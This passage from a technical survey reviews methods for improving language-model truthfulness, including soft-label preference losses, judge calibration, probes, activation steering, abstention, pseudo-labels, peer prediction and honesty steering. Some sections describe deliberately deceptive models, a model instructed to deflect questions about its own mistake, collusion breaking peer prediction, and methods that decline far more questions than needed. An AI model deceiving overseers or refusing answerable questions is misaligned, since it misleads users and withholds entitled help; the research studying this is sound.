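Robust means and corrected losses are meant to find unreliable labels after labelling, but the labeller often has some idea which labels are unreliable when assigning them. A judge model might assign a 95% probability of being correct to one answer, 55% to a second and 45% to a third. With true/false labels, training pushes just as hard toward the second answer as toward the first, and away from the third, although the judge gives the second and third almost the same probability. The pairwise loss needs only a small change to use these probabilities.

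### The soft-label loss

Let m be the margin between answers A and B (A's reward minus B's), and let q be the probability that A is the better answer. The soft-label loss is

loss = −[q·log σ(m) + (1 − q)·log σ(−m)]

The first term is the ordinary loss with A preferred, and the second is the ordinary loss with B preferred. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − q, so training raises the margin while σ(m) is below q and lowers it while σ(m) is above q. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

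m = log(q/(1 − q))

The best margin is 2.20 for q = 0.9 and 0 for q = 0.5. For q = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, which no finite margin minimises. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) attributes over-optimisation in DPO to this, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why DPO makes models overconfident.

Random errors in true/false labels also limit the margin, but the limit is the same for every pair. With soft labels, the limit is higher for pairs the labeller is more sure about.

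Calibrated labels don't guarantee a calibrated model, because rewards measure change from a reference model. The best margin therefore determines how far the model should move from the reference, not how likely it should be to give the right answer. Suppose the reference model is half as likely to give the true answer as the false one. With β = 1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies that ratio by 9, making the true answer 4.5 times as likely as the false one. With β = 0.1, which worked best for DPO in one of the 2024 paper's experiments, the same margin would multiply the ratio by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

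### What overconfident labels cost

Suppose a labeller gives many pairs a label of 0.95, but the favoured answer is better in only 70% of them. The best margin for a label of 0.95 is 2.94, but the best margin for a 70% rate is only 0.85. The last column below shows the average loss at each margin when the favoured answer is better 70% of the time.

| Label | Best margin for that label | Average loss if right 70% of the time |
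|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.93 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

By this measure, training on the 0.95 labels is worse than not training at all, which would leave the margin at 0 and the loss at 0.69. Labels that are slightly too cautious do little harm, since labels of 0.6 give a loss only 0.02 above the minimum.

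The table assumes training reaches the best margin for each label. If the labeller's errors are random and the edit responds only to truth, the wrong labels partly cancel the right ones. The average label on the true answer is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, which limits the margin to 0.75. Training is more likely to reach 2.94 when the errors follow a pattern the edit can learn, for example when a judge model consistently accepts popular misconceptions.

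### From two correctness probabilities to a preference

A labeller often rates one answer at a time, but the pairwise loss needs the probability that one answer is better than the other. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of being correct and B a 0.3 chance, and the two are independent. The chance that only A is correct is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that only B is correct is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If exactly one of them is correct, the probability that it is A is

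q = 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06) = 0.90

The best margin is then 2.23, the log-odds that A is correct minus the log-odds that B is correct. The ideal reward for each answer is therefore its log-odds of being correct, up to a constant.

In the remaining 38% of cases, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so neither ranks above the other on truth. One option is to multiply the pair's loss by 0.62, which leaves the best margin unchanged but gives the pair less influence. Another is to count those cases as ties, which gives q = 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75 and lowers the best margin to 1.10.

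Independence fails whenever the truth of one answer affects the truth of the other, as these examples show.

| Relation between the answers | Correctness labels | q if independent | Correct q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Yes" and "No" | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Two dates for the same event | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrases | 0.8 and 0.75 | 0.57 | No preference |

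The formula counts the same evidence twice when the two answers contradict each other, as "Yes" and "No" do. The correct formula in that case is the first probability divided by the sum of both. This version is probably more useful for TruthfulQA, where the false answers usually contradict the true ones. The judge's errors can also be related even when the answers are not, because an error in interpreting the question may affect both judgments. Asking the judge to compare the two answers directly avoids assuming independence, although it takes more calls when a question has many answers.

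QRAE would need a different loss to use these probabilities, because its current loss compares the average rewards of two fixed groups. The new loss could compare individual pairs, each with its own q. Comparing the best answer with other truthful answers would still need a separate label, because a probability of being correct doesn't measure how comprehensive an answer is.

### Calibrating a judge's scores

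*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get a probability from a judge model: asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the verdicts, asking the model to state a number, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the words for each verdict. The 2024 paper on soft labels used the third method. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-L which of two answers was better and read the probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)". They averaged over both orders of the answers because judge models tend to favour answers in a particular position. Most of the resulting labels for the original pairs in popular preference datasets were between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers created more closely matched pairs to get a wider range.

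Raw probabilities like these need checking against a sample with known labels. If s is the judge's score, temperature scaling replaces it with

g(s) = σ(logit(s)/T), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s))

The researcher chooses T to fit the known labels. With T = 3.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.60. However, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, even if far fewer than half of the answers with that score are correct. Platt scaling can fix this with σ(a·logit(s) + b), where b moves all the scores up or down.

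Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any set of steps that never goes down as the score rises. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a person marks them wrong, right, wrong and right. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method averages their labels, 1 and 0, and the calibrated scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A sample this small can bring back the problem that soft labels are meant to solve, because a label of 1 has no finite best margin. Capping the labels at, say, 0.95 would prevent this.

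*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to fit the scores of three judge models to 330 scores from expert panels. The judges had been stricter than the experts, so this calibration raised their scores. It also made the judges agree with one another much more closely, but the scores covered a narrower range because the top score was still 5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also takes answer length into account when calibrating, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. This ranked answers more accurately than using the judge's score alone.

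More flexible calibration methods don't always help. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares calibration methods on 2,000 texts by how well they match the spread of emotions that people reported. Isotonic regression brought three models closer to the human labels but made a fourth slightly worse: Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which was already fairly balanced.

### Why calibration can fail on new topics

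*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how judges calibrated on one task perform on another. It used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and TruthfulQA, for 448 combinations of judge, calibration task and test task. The judges rated answers from a small Qwen model, and mostly automatic rules determined which answers were correct.

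| Calibration | Change in Brier score | Expected calibration error | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling on another task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling on another task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression on another task | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 answers from the test task | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |

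Temperature scaling was the safest choice, probably because it has only one number to fit. Each calibration on another task used 24 answers, which puts flexible methods at a disadvantage. Sixteen labels from the test task worked better than 24 from another task. A calibration error of 0.254 is still very large, though test samples of 24 answers probably inflate it.

Calibrating a judge on another task can be less useful when the judge is better. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of combinations. Afrin and Shihab found the same tendency with one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best raw Brier score in the study, at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the test task improved it by 0.052.

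Afrin and Shihab also prove that some labels from the new topic are necessary for any guarantee. Suppose a judge gives every answer on two topics the same score, but 25% of the answers are correct on one topic and 75% on the other. Without labels, a calibration method can't distinguish the two topics. It must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

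A change in difficulty can have a similar effect. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a language model using a judge's calibrated probability as the reward. The judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set but overconfident on hard problems, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The paper recommends recalibrating the judge on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training, so the model didn't learn to fool the judge more often.

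None of the three standard calibration methods can correct a judge's ranking of answers, because they never reverse the order of two scores. If a judge scores a popular misconception higher than the truth, calibration can at best make the two scores equal. This is one reason to include misconceptions as well as ordinary factual questions in the sample that people label.

### A probability can be a target or a weight

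Researchers first used the soft-label loss to deal with labelling errors. Conservative DPO (Mitchell, 2023) gives every preferred answer the same label of 1 − e, where e is the estimated error rate. If the errors are random and occur at that rate, conservative DPO counts them twice. With 20% errors, the average label on the better answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which limits the margin to 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) removes the effect of the errors on average, which also removes the limit.

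Both methods need an estimate of the error rate. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rates of 5% to 20% cover most human preference data, but Im and Li cite estimates above 25% for the popular HH-RLHF dataset.

More recent methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a pair has no influence if its label is as likely to be wrong as right, and training reverses the preference if the label is more likely to be wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and uses

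loss = −log[w·σ(m) + (1 − w)·σ(−m)]

This loss looks much like the soft-label loss, but with w = 0.8, it keeps falling toward 0.22 as the margin grows. The weight represents doubt about whether the labeller recorded the right preference, and it doesn't limit how much better one answer can be than the other.

The same paper shows why wrong labels are hard to identify from the labels alone. Suppose correct and reversed labels are equally common. Someone who sees a single label and knows the true margin between the two answers would still misjudge whether the label is reversed at least 27% of the time at a margin of 1, and at least 5% of the time at a margin of 3. A labeller's stated probability of being correct can provide information that the true/false label lacks.

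The 2024 paper on soft labels also found that a probability may work better as a weight than as a target. Its researchers trained a small PaLM model to write plans for everyday activities, then compared the plans with those of GPT-4. Ordinary DPO with hard labels won 66.2% of the comparisons, while the soft-label loss won only 35.7%. Their own method, Geometric DPO, won 72.4%. It uses

loss = −log σ((2q − 1)·m)

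A label of 0.9 multiplies the margin by 0.8, and a label of 0.5 removes the pair from training. The loss has no finite optimum for any label other than 0.5, so a label closer to 0.5 reduces a pair's influence but doesn't set a target for its margin.

Surprisingly, the soft-label loss was the best of these three at predicting which of two plans the labeller would prefer. The researchers suggest that matching the labels' probabilities is a different goal from writing good answers. A model that always writes its most probable answer may need a large margin before that answer changes.

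It is unclear how far this applies to truthfulness steering. The experiment trained a model's weights, and the same PaLM 2-L model produced both the labels and the final verdicts. A label of 0.6 for two plans may also mean that both are good or that people want different things from a plan, whereas for two contradictory factual answers it reflects the labeller's uncertainty about which is true. A sensible test for steering would compare the soft-label loss with Geometric DPO on the same calibrated labels, and score written answers as well as multiple choice.

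### CORAL: learning what the model's probability leaves out

Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL) starts with true/false labels and learns probabilities from them. Miao and colleagues released it in February 2026 and later presented it at the ICML machine-learning conference. For each option in a multiple-choice question, they compute the residual

r = y − p

where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and p is the probability that the model gives the option. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3, the residual is 0.7. If it gives a wrong option 0.5, the residual is −0.5.

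The method appends each option to the question and runs the model once per option. It averages the activations of the option's tokens at one layer, then trains a probe, a small neural network with four hidden layers, to predict the residual from that average. Because the main training loss is squared error, the probe's ideal prediction is the average residual among options with similar activations. Adding this to p gives the share of such options that are correct, which is a calibrated probability. A second loss term shrinks the predictions somewhat to reduce overfitting.

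When the model answers a new question, CORAL subtracts the mean prediction so that the corrections add up to 0. It then adds these corrections to the model's probabilities, replaces any negative results with 0, and rescales the total to 1. A strength γ scales the corrections, and γ = 1 worked best.

Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the probe predicts residuals of −0.10, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.03. Subtracting their mean of 0.03 gives corrections of −0.13, 0.27, −0.08 and −0.06. Adding these to the original probabilities gives 0.37, 0.57, 0.02 and 0.04, so the model's choice changes from the first option to the second.

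Miao and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek. They trained one probe on 8,400 questions from MMLU and another on questions from CommonsenseQA and the reading test RACE. The table compares CORAL with putting worked examples in the prompt. Results are percentages averaged over the three models.

| Test | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with CORAL | Calibration error with examples | Calibration error with CORAL |
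|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.8 | 64.1 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| RACE | 58.5 | 73.0 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 | 77.2 | 14.3 | 9.2 |

The paper's headline 10% gain in accuracy is relative. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and most of that came from RACE. Calibration improved more consistently, with the average calibration error falling from 13.1% to 5.6%. Inference-Time Intervention averaged 62.5% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for worked examples.

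The second probe also helped on four other tests without retraining. Average accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and calibration error fell from 16.3% to 6.7%. The accuracy gains ranged from 1.9 points on a mathematics test to 14.4 on the science questions in OpenBookQA. The probe therefore probably learned more than the style of its training datasets, although all the tests were multiple choice.

Miao and colleagues call CORAL a steering method, but its formula changes the probabilities of the options without changing the activations. It therefore needs a fixed list of complete answers, which isn't available when a model writes its own answer. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The model could write several answers and the probe could be used to choose among them, but that would only help if at least one was correct.

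### Letting a probability set the steering strength

A probability can also control how strongly a method edits activations. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability h that an activation comes from unwanted text. If the steering method would change an activation z to T(z), their method uses

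z′ = (1 − h)·z + h·T(z)

For a steering vector d with strength α, this is the same as adding h·α·d. The method makes the full edit when h is 1 and leaves the activation unchanged when h is 0. It recomputes h for every token, so the size of the edit can change within an answer.

In a test on toxic language, the classifiers were trained on 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences. On a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, contrastive activation addition lowered the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the classifiers lowered it to 9.8%, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at 73.0%. Because the classifiers reduced the steering of ordinary text, toxic text could be steered more strongly.

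The probabilities were well calibrated on 600 new comments from the same dataset, with errors of 0.025 to 0.049 for the three models. The method doesn't strictly need calibrated probabilities, only higher ones for the activations that need more steering. If every h were half as large as it should be, doubling α would give the same edit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the classifiers' training activations. Once the activations carried no useful information, the classifiers assigned every input a probability of around 0.5. The method then behaved like ordinary steering at about half strength, which a larger α could correct. The probability was around 0.5 because there were equal numbers of toxic and ordinary sentences. With three times as many toxic sentences, a classifier trained on uninformative activations would give about 0.75.

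An alternative version multiplies each layer's steering strength by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy at that layer, or by 0 if A is below 50%. A layer is therefore not steered if its classifier does no better than chance. If e is the classifier's error rate, this factor equals 1 − 2e, and random labelling errors at rate e shrink a mean difference by the same factor.

Noise in the activations is a milder test than systematic labelling errors, because a classifier can learn the pattern in those errors. If a labeller marked popular misconceptions as true, for example, a classifier trained on those labels could learn to switch steering off just when the model repeats one.

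Truthfulness is harder to detect early than toxicity. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier reading only the question gave most TruthfulQA questions a probability of truthfulness between 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves little basis for varying the steering strength by question. The paper's method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking, therefore checks the answer as the model writes it.

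After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average estimate exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last 10 tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering. The steering strength is the average multiplied by a constant. With a threshold of 0.4 and a constant of 60, for example, an average of 0.6 gives a strength of 36, while an average of 0.3 gives no steering.

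Cheng and colleagues compared several versions on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages.

| Version | True*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Fixed strength for every answer | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Fixed strength for flagged answers only | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| Strength set by the probability (full method) | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Full method without going back 10 tokens | 62.1 | 35.0 |
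| Decision based on the question only | 72.6 | 41.9 |

Using the probability to decide when to steer helped more than using it to set the steering strength. In written answers, setting the strength this way scored slightly lower than steering flagged answers at a fixed strength. It helped only in multiple choice, where the classifier receives a complete candidate answer. Without backtracking, True*Info was lower than with no steering, probably because the model had already written the false statement when steering began. The full method raised truthfulness from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered informativeness from 99.5% to 85.8%.

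Calibration matters more for the threshold than for the strength, because a larger steering constant has no effect when no steering is applied. True*Info scores were similar at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5 but fell sharply at 0.6. The probes are also trained on the last token of complete answers but are used on unfinished ones. For a threshold of 0.4 to mean a 40% chance of a false answer, researchers would need to calibrate the probes on partial answers, labeled by whether the finished answers were true.

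## Queries whose answers cannot be checked

All the methods described so far need some answers that someone has already checked for truth, even if only to calibrate a judge or a probe. For some queries, labellers have no available way to check the answers. Both the reason for this and the most useful answer vary from query to query.

| Why the labeller can't check | Example | What a useful answer could contain |
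|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Will this bill pass next year? | A probability |
| The evidence is private or costly | Did my landlord read my letter? | What evidence would settle it |
| Only experts can judge | Is this proof in algebraic geometry correct? | A verdict, which may well be right |
| The question rests on a false premise | Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school? | A correction of the premise |
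| The statement is neither true nor false | Is Bach better than Mozart? | What the choice depends on |

The Einstein question is the easiest to label. No explanation of why he failed can be true, but a labeller can look up whether he failed and mark a correction as truthful. A specialist could determine whether the proof is correct, so only some labellers would be unable to check that query. Neither evidence nor expertise would settle the question about Bach.

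Which queries can be checked also changes over time. A forecast becomes checkable once the event has happened, and software can check a difficult proof once someone has written it in a formal language. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses such software in training. Its method takes the most common of the model's sampled answers and accepts it only if the software verifies a formal proof of it. Better proof checkers will make more mathematics verifiable, but they won't help with the questions about the landlord or Bach.

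### What QRAE does with these queries

Liao and colleagues write that QRAE's reliance on a truth hierarchy "may limit its use for queries that cannot be verified for correctness". They suggest adapting the hierarchy to the user's intent, but they report no experiments on unverifiable queries, so readers have to infer most of the consequences from the method.

The simplest option during training is to drop queries whose answers cannot be checked. Liao and colleagues did something similar when they asked GPT-4 for answer variants only where the question was clearly defined. Dropping these queries keeps bad labels out, but it also leaves the edit untrained on queries of this kind, which will still come up after training.

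The labeller can also guess. If the labeller tosses a coin, half the labels are wrong and the factor 1 − 2e is zero, so these pairs add only noise to the mean difference. If such pairs make up 20% of the data, the steering vector keeps 80% of its length. This calculation assumes random guesses, but real guesses probably follow a pattern. A labeller who always picks the more cautious answer would turn the vector toward cautious wording. A soft label of 0.5 avoids this because its best margin is 0.

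The researcher can also label abstention as the truthful answer. Suppose that "I have no comment" adds a fixed vector c to an answer's activation. If 5% of the truthful answers and none of the untruthful ones are abstentions, the steering vector contains 0.05·c. Steering would then push the model toward declining every question, including those with well-known answers. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that LLaMA declined more often as they increased the strength of Inference-Time Intervention.

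QRAE edits the activations even when a user asks a question whose answer cannot be checked. It always selects the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores, and no step tests whether the question has a checkable answer. The estimator might predict low scores for such a question, which would make the edit weak, but nothing in its training specifically encourages this, since every training question came with truthful and untruthful answers. The edit's effect on forecasts and matters of taste is unknown.

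### Abstention as the fallback

QRAE gave non-committal answers to 36 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Liao and colleagues consider this close to the 56 questions for which the benchmark calls for such an answer, but they don't report how many of the 36 questions were among those 56. Even if all of them were, QRAE gave informative answers to the other 20.

A higher informativeness score isn't always better, because a model that matched the benchmark exactly would be informative on 93.1% of the questions. QRAE's 95% is therefore slightly too high, and the 98.4% for worked examples in the prompt is further off.

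LITO, a method that declines to answer when uncertainty is high, has the opposite problem. In the same comparison, it scored 84.6% on truthfulness but 62.3% on informativeness, which means it gave about 308 uninformative answers when the benchmark requires 56. Its True*Info score was 52.6%, below the unsteered model's 62.0%.

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LITO, a method its designers developed after they noticed that different questions need different steering strengths. LITO applies Inference-Time Intervention at five strengths to get five answers. It averages the final-layer activations over each answer's tokens, and a small recurrent network takes the five averages in order and estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Among the answers with an estimated probability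 above 0.5, LITO returns the one to which the language model gave the highest average token probability. If there are none, it returns "I have no comment".

LITO still needs correctness labels to train its network. GPT-4 or a smaller language model assigned them by comparing answers with references. When a query's answer can't be checked, LITO declines to respond if the activations resemble those of wrong answers to checkable questions. This may work when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but a model can be just as confident about a question nobody can answer as about one with a known answer.

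To avoid rewarding constant abstention, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combine truthfulness with accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly:

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

As with True*Info, a model that always declines to answer scores 0. On Natural Questions, LITO raised the score of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters from 29.2 to 38.8. On TruthfulQA, it raised the score from 45.1 to 49.6, about the same as the 49.9 from the best single steering strength, which was chosen after seeing the results.

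The TA score still rewards some indiscriminate abstention. Suppose a model always answers and is right 10% of the time, which gives it a score of 10. If it declined to answer a random 44% of the questions, its accuracy would fall to 5.6%, but its truthfulness would rise to 50% and its score to 16.7. Random abstention can raise the score whenever accuracy is below 50%, but it can't explain all of LITO's gains. On Natural Questions, LITO raised GPT2-large's score from 12.2 to 27.2. If the original model always answered, random abstention could have raised its score only to about 18.6.

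Abstention suits some unverifiable queries better than others. "I have no comment" is a reasonable answer about the landlord's letter, but it would leave the Einstein myth uncorrected and withhold a possibly correct verdict on the proof. A probability would be more useful for the bill, and someone could later check the calibration of many such forecasts.

### Labels from majority votes

A researcher can still label answers without an answer key, for example by using the model's own consistency. The researcher samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct and the others as wrong.

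*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with two possible answers, labeling by majority vote works only if the model is right more than half the time. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 15%, so adding votes makes the label less reliable on the questions the model usually gets wrong, where it needs correcting.

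*TRUER* (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on its own majority votes and found that 82% of the reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers. Training can also amplify a weak consensus. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that under a common way of scaling rewards, the weight on a winning answer is √((1 − f)/f), where f is its share of the samples. An answer with 50% of the samples gets a weight of 1, and one with 10% gets a weight of 3. The paper's method therefore gives no answer a positive label when the consensus is weak.

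Majority votes often work nearly as well as real labels on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) attributes this to the pattern of the errors. Across five models, errors on different questions pointed in unrelated directions, so they cancelled out in a large batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of training, but flipping the same proportion according to a single rule destroyed it. The pattern of the errors matters more than their number, as it does for a mean difference, and popular misconceptions may well produce errors that share a pattern.

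### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole dataset instead of within one question. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each claim a true/false label and scores the whole set of labels:

score = a·(sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model computes each label's probability after reading all the other labelled claims, and a is a constant. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can recognise. The contradiction term prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling every claim true.

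The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on.

On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on these labels matched one trained on the correct labels, while an 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse. This is encouraging because labeling the same claims by whether people commonly believe them would also be coherent. But Llama 3 was released well after TruthfulQA, so its training data may have included the answers.

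The method can also outperform human labellers. It reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people. But it can only find concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

A method may also pick up a more prominent concept instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods on datasets with this problem, and all of them performed worse. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions, which have no factual answer. Combining several predictors helped with some competing features but didn't solve the problem. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed without correct labels.

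*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence can work at all. It treats the pretrained model as the best available guide to which sets of labels are plausible, and coherence as a way to avoid overfitting a few known labels. On this account the complete training process is still semi-supervised. (Pseudo-labels extended from a few labelled answers also need that starting point.)

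### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses several models and rewards an answer for helping to predict the others' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from research on how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer:

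score = log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

If the source answer raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the source answer lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The method repeats this calculation for every pair of participants and every expert. The expert doesn't judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

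Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then ranked answers by peer prediction and trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than ranking the answers with a 7-billion-parameter judge model. In separate tests, judge models did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

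The experiment used answer pairs to train the model's weights. BiPO needs the same kind of pairs, so they could also be used to train a steering vector. The extra computation is moderate. Scoring two models on 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 GPU-hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge model to evaluate one model.

If all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, the method theoretically guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by changing its strategy alone. A large and varied group can make up for differing expectations. The guarantee doesn't cover models that collude, and it doesn't ensure that honest answers are correct. If most models sincerely hold the same misconception, an answer that repeats it can predict the others very well.

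### Honesty steering without an answer key

Steering can target honesty directly by contrasting honest and dishonest behaviour instead of using labelled answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built such a contrast from 50 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model that it made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asks about the mistake. Each prompt has two versions, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect.

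The model writes an answer under each version. A linear classifier learns to separate the average activations of the two sets of answers, which gives an honesty direction and a boundary. The researchers invented the mistakes, so they didn't have to establish any facts about the world.

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of applying this direction. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two edit only the activations on the dishonest side of the boundary. One moves them to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary, so activations farther from it move more. The table shows results in percent for a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, which is much larger than the models in most steering experiments.

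| Steering | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 77.1 | About 69 |
| To a fixed target | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Reflection | 75.5 | 78.9 |

The method with the highest honesty score also lost 16.4 points on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. In this model, the activations of ordinary text often fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method makes large edits where none are needed. Reflection barely moves activations near the boundary. Its honesty score is 5.7 points lower than the fixed target's, but it keeps most of the model's accuracy.

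Steering with an honesty vector can also make a model less honest. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, steering one layer lowered honesty on the MASK benchmark from 27.0% to 24.4%, while spreading the edit across layers, with the most weight in the middle, raised it to 33.9%. Spreading the edit worked better than both no steering and single-layer steering on six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral, where steering one layer gave 40.7% and spreading the edit gave 32.9%. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and reported results on all of it, which may slightly inflate the gains.

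### AntiPaSTO: two words instead of labels

The only supervision in *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) is the choice of two words, "honest" and "dishonest". The method trains on 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in which of these words describes the model. It records the activations at the last token, before the model answers, and uses their difference as the honesty axis.

Clark's method then trains a small adjustment to how selected layers transform their input. Coefficients of +1 and −1 should move activations in opposite directions along the axis. Additional loss terms keep the text coherent and make the model's preferences change in a consistent order. Training doesn't determine which sign means "honest", so Clark uses a small validation set to identify it. Contrast-Consistent Search also needs a few labels at the end for this reason.

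The test consists of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. The main score, Steering F1, rewards intended changes of answer and penalises unintended ones. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a carefully written prompt, 4.5 for a prompt telling the model to be honest or dishonest, and 0 for a vector computed without training.

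But the edit changed a larger share of answers to control questions, such as the model's favourite colour, than of answers about honesty (47.0% versus 29.9%). The simple prompt changed 13.4% and 10.0%, respectively. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, going from −1 to +1 shifted the log-odds by 1.6 on arbitrary preferences and by 0.8 on honesty questions. The vector may partly represent a general tendency to choose certain options.

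Results also depend on the random starting point, and larger models are harder to steer. With the default settings, the score was 5.5 on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. After a search for better settings, it reached 43.9 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but only 9.4 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These scores measure how much weight a model gives to honesty when choosing an action, not whether its factual claims are true.

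### Why sincere mistakes remain

Honesty steering needs no answer key, so it can be applied to unverifiable queries, but without a key it can't correct a sincere mistake. A model that consistently repeats the myth about Einstein is honest by MASK's definition, so steering it toward honesty would not correct its answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let k be the share of the model's beliefs that are correct, and h the share of its statements that match its beliefs. If lies are equally common for correct and incorrect beliefs, then

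accuracy = h·k + (1 − h)·(1 − k)

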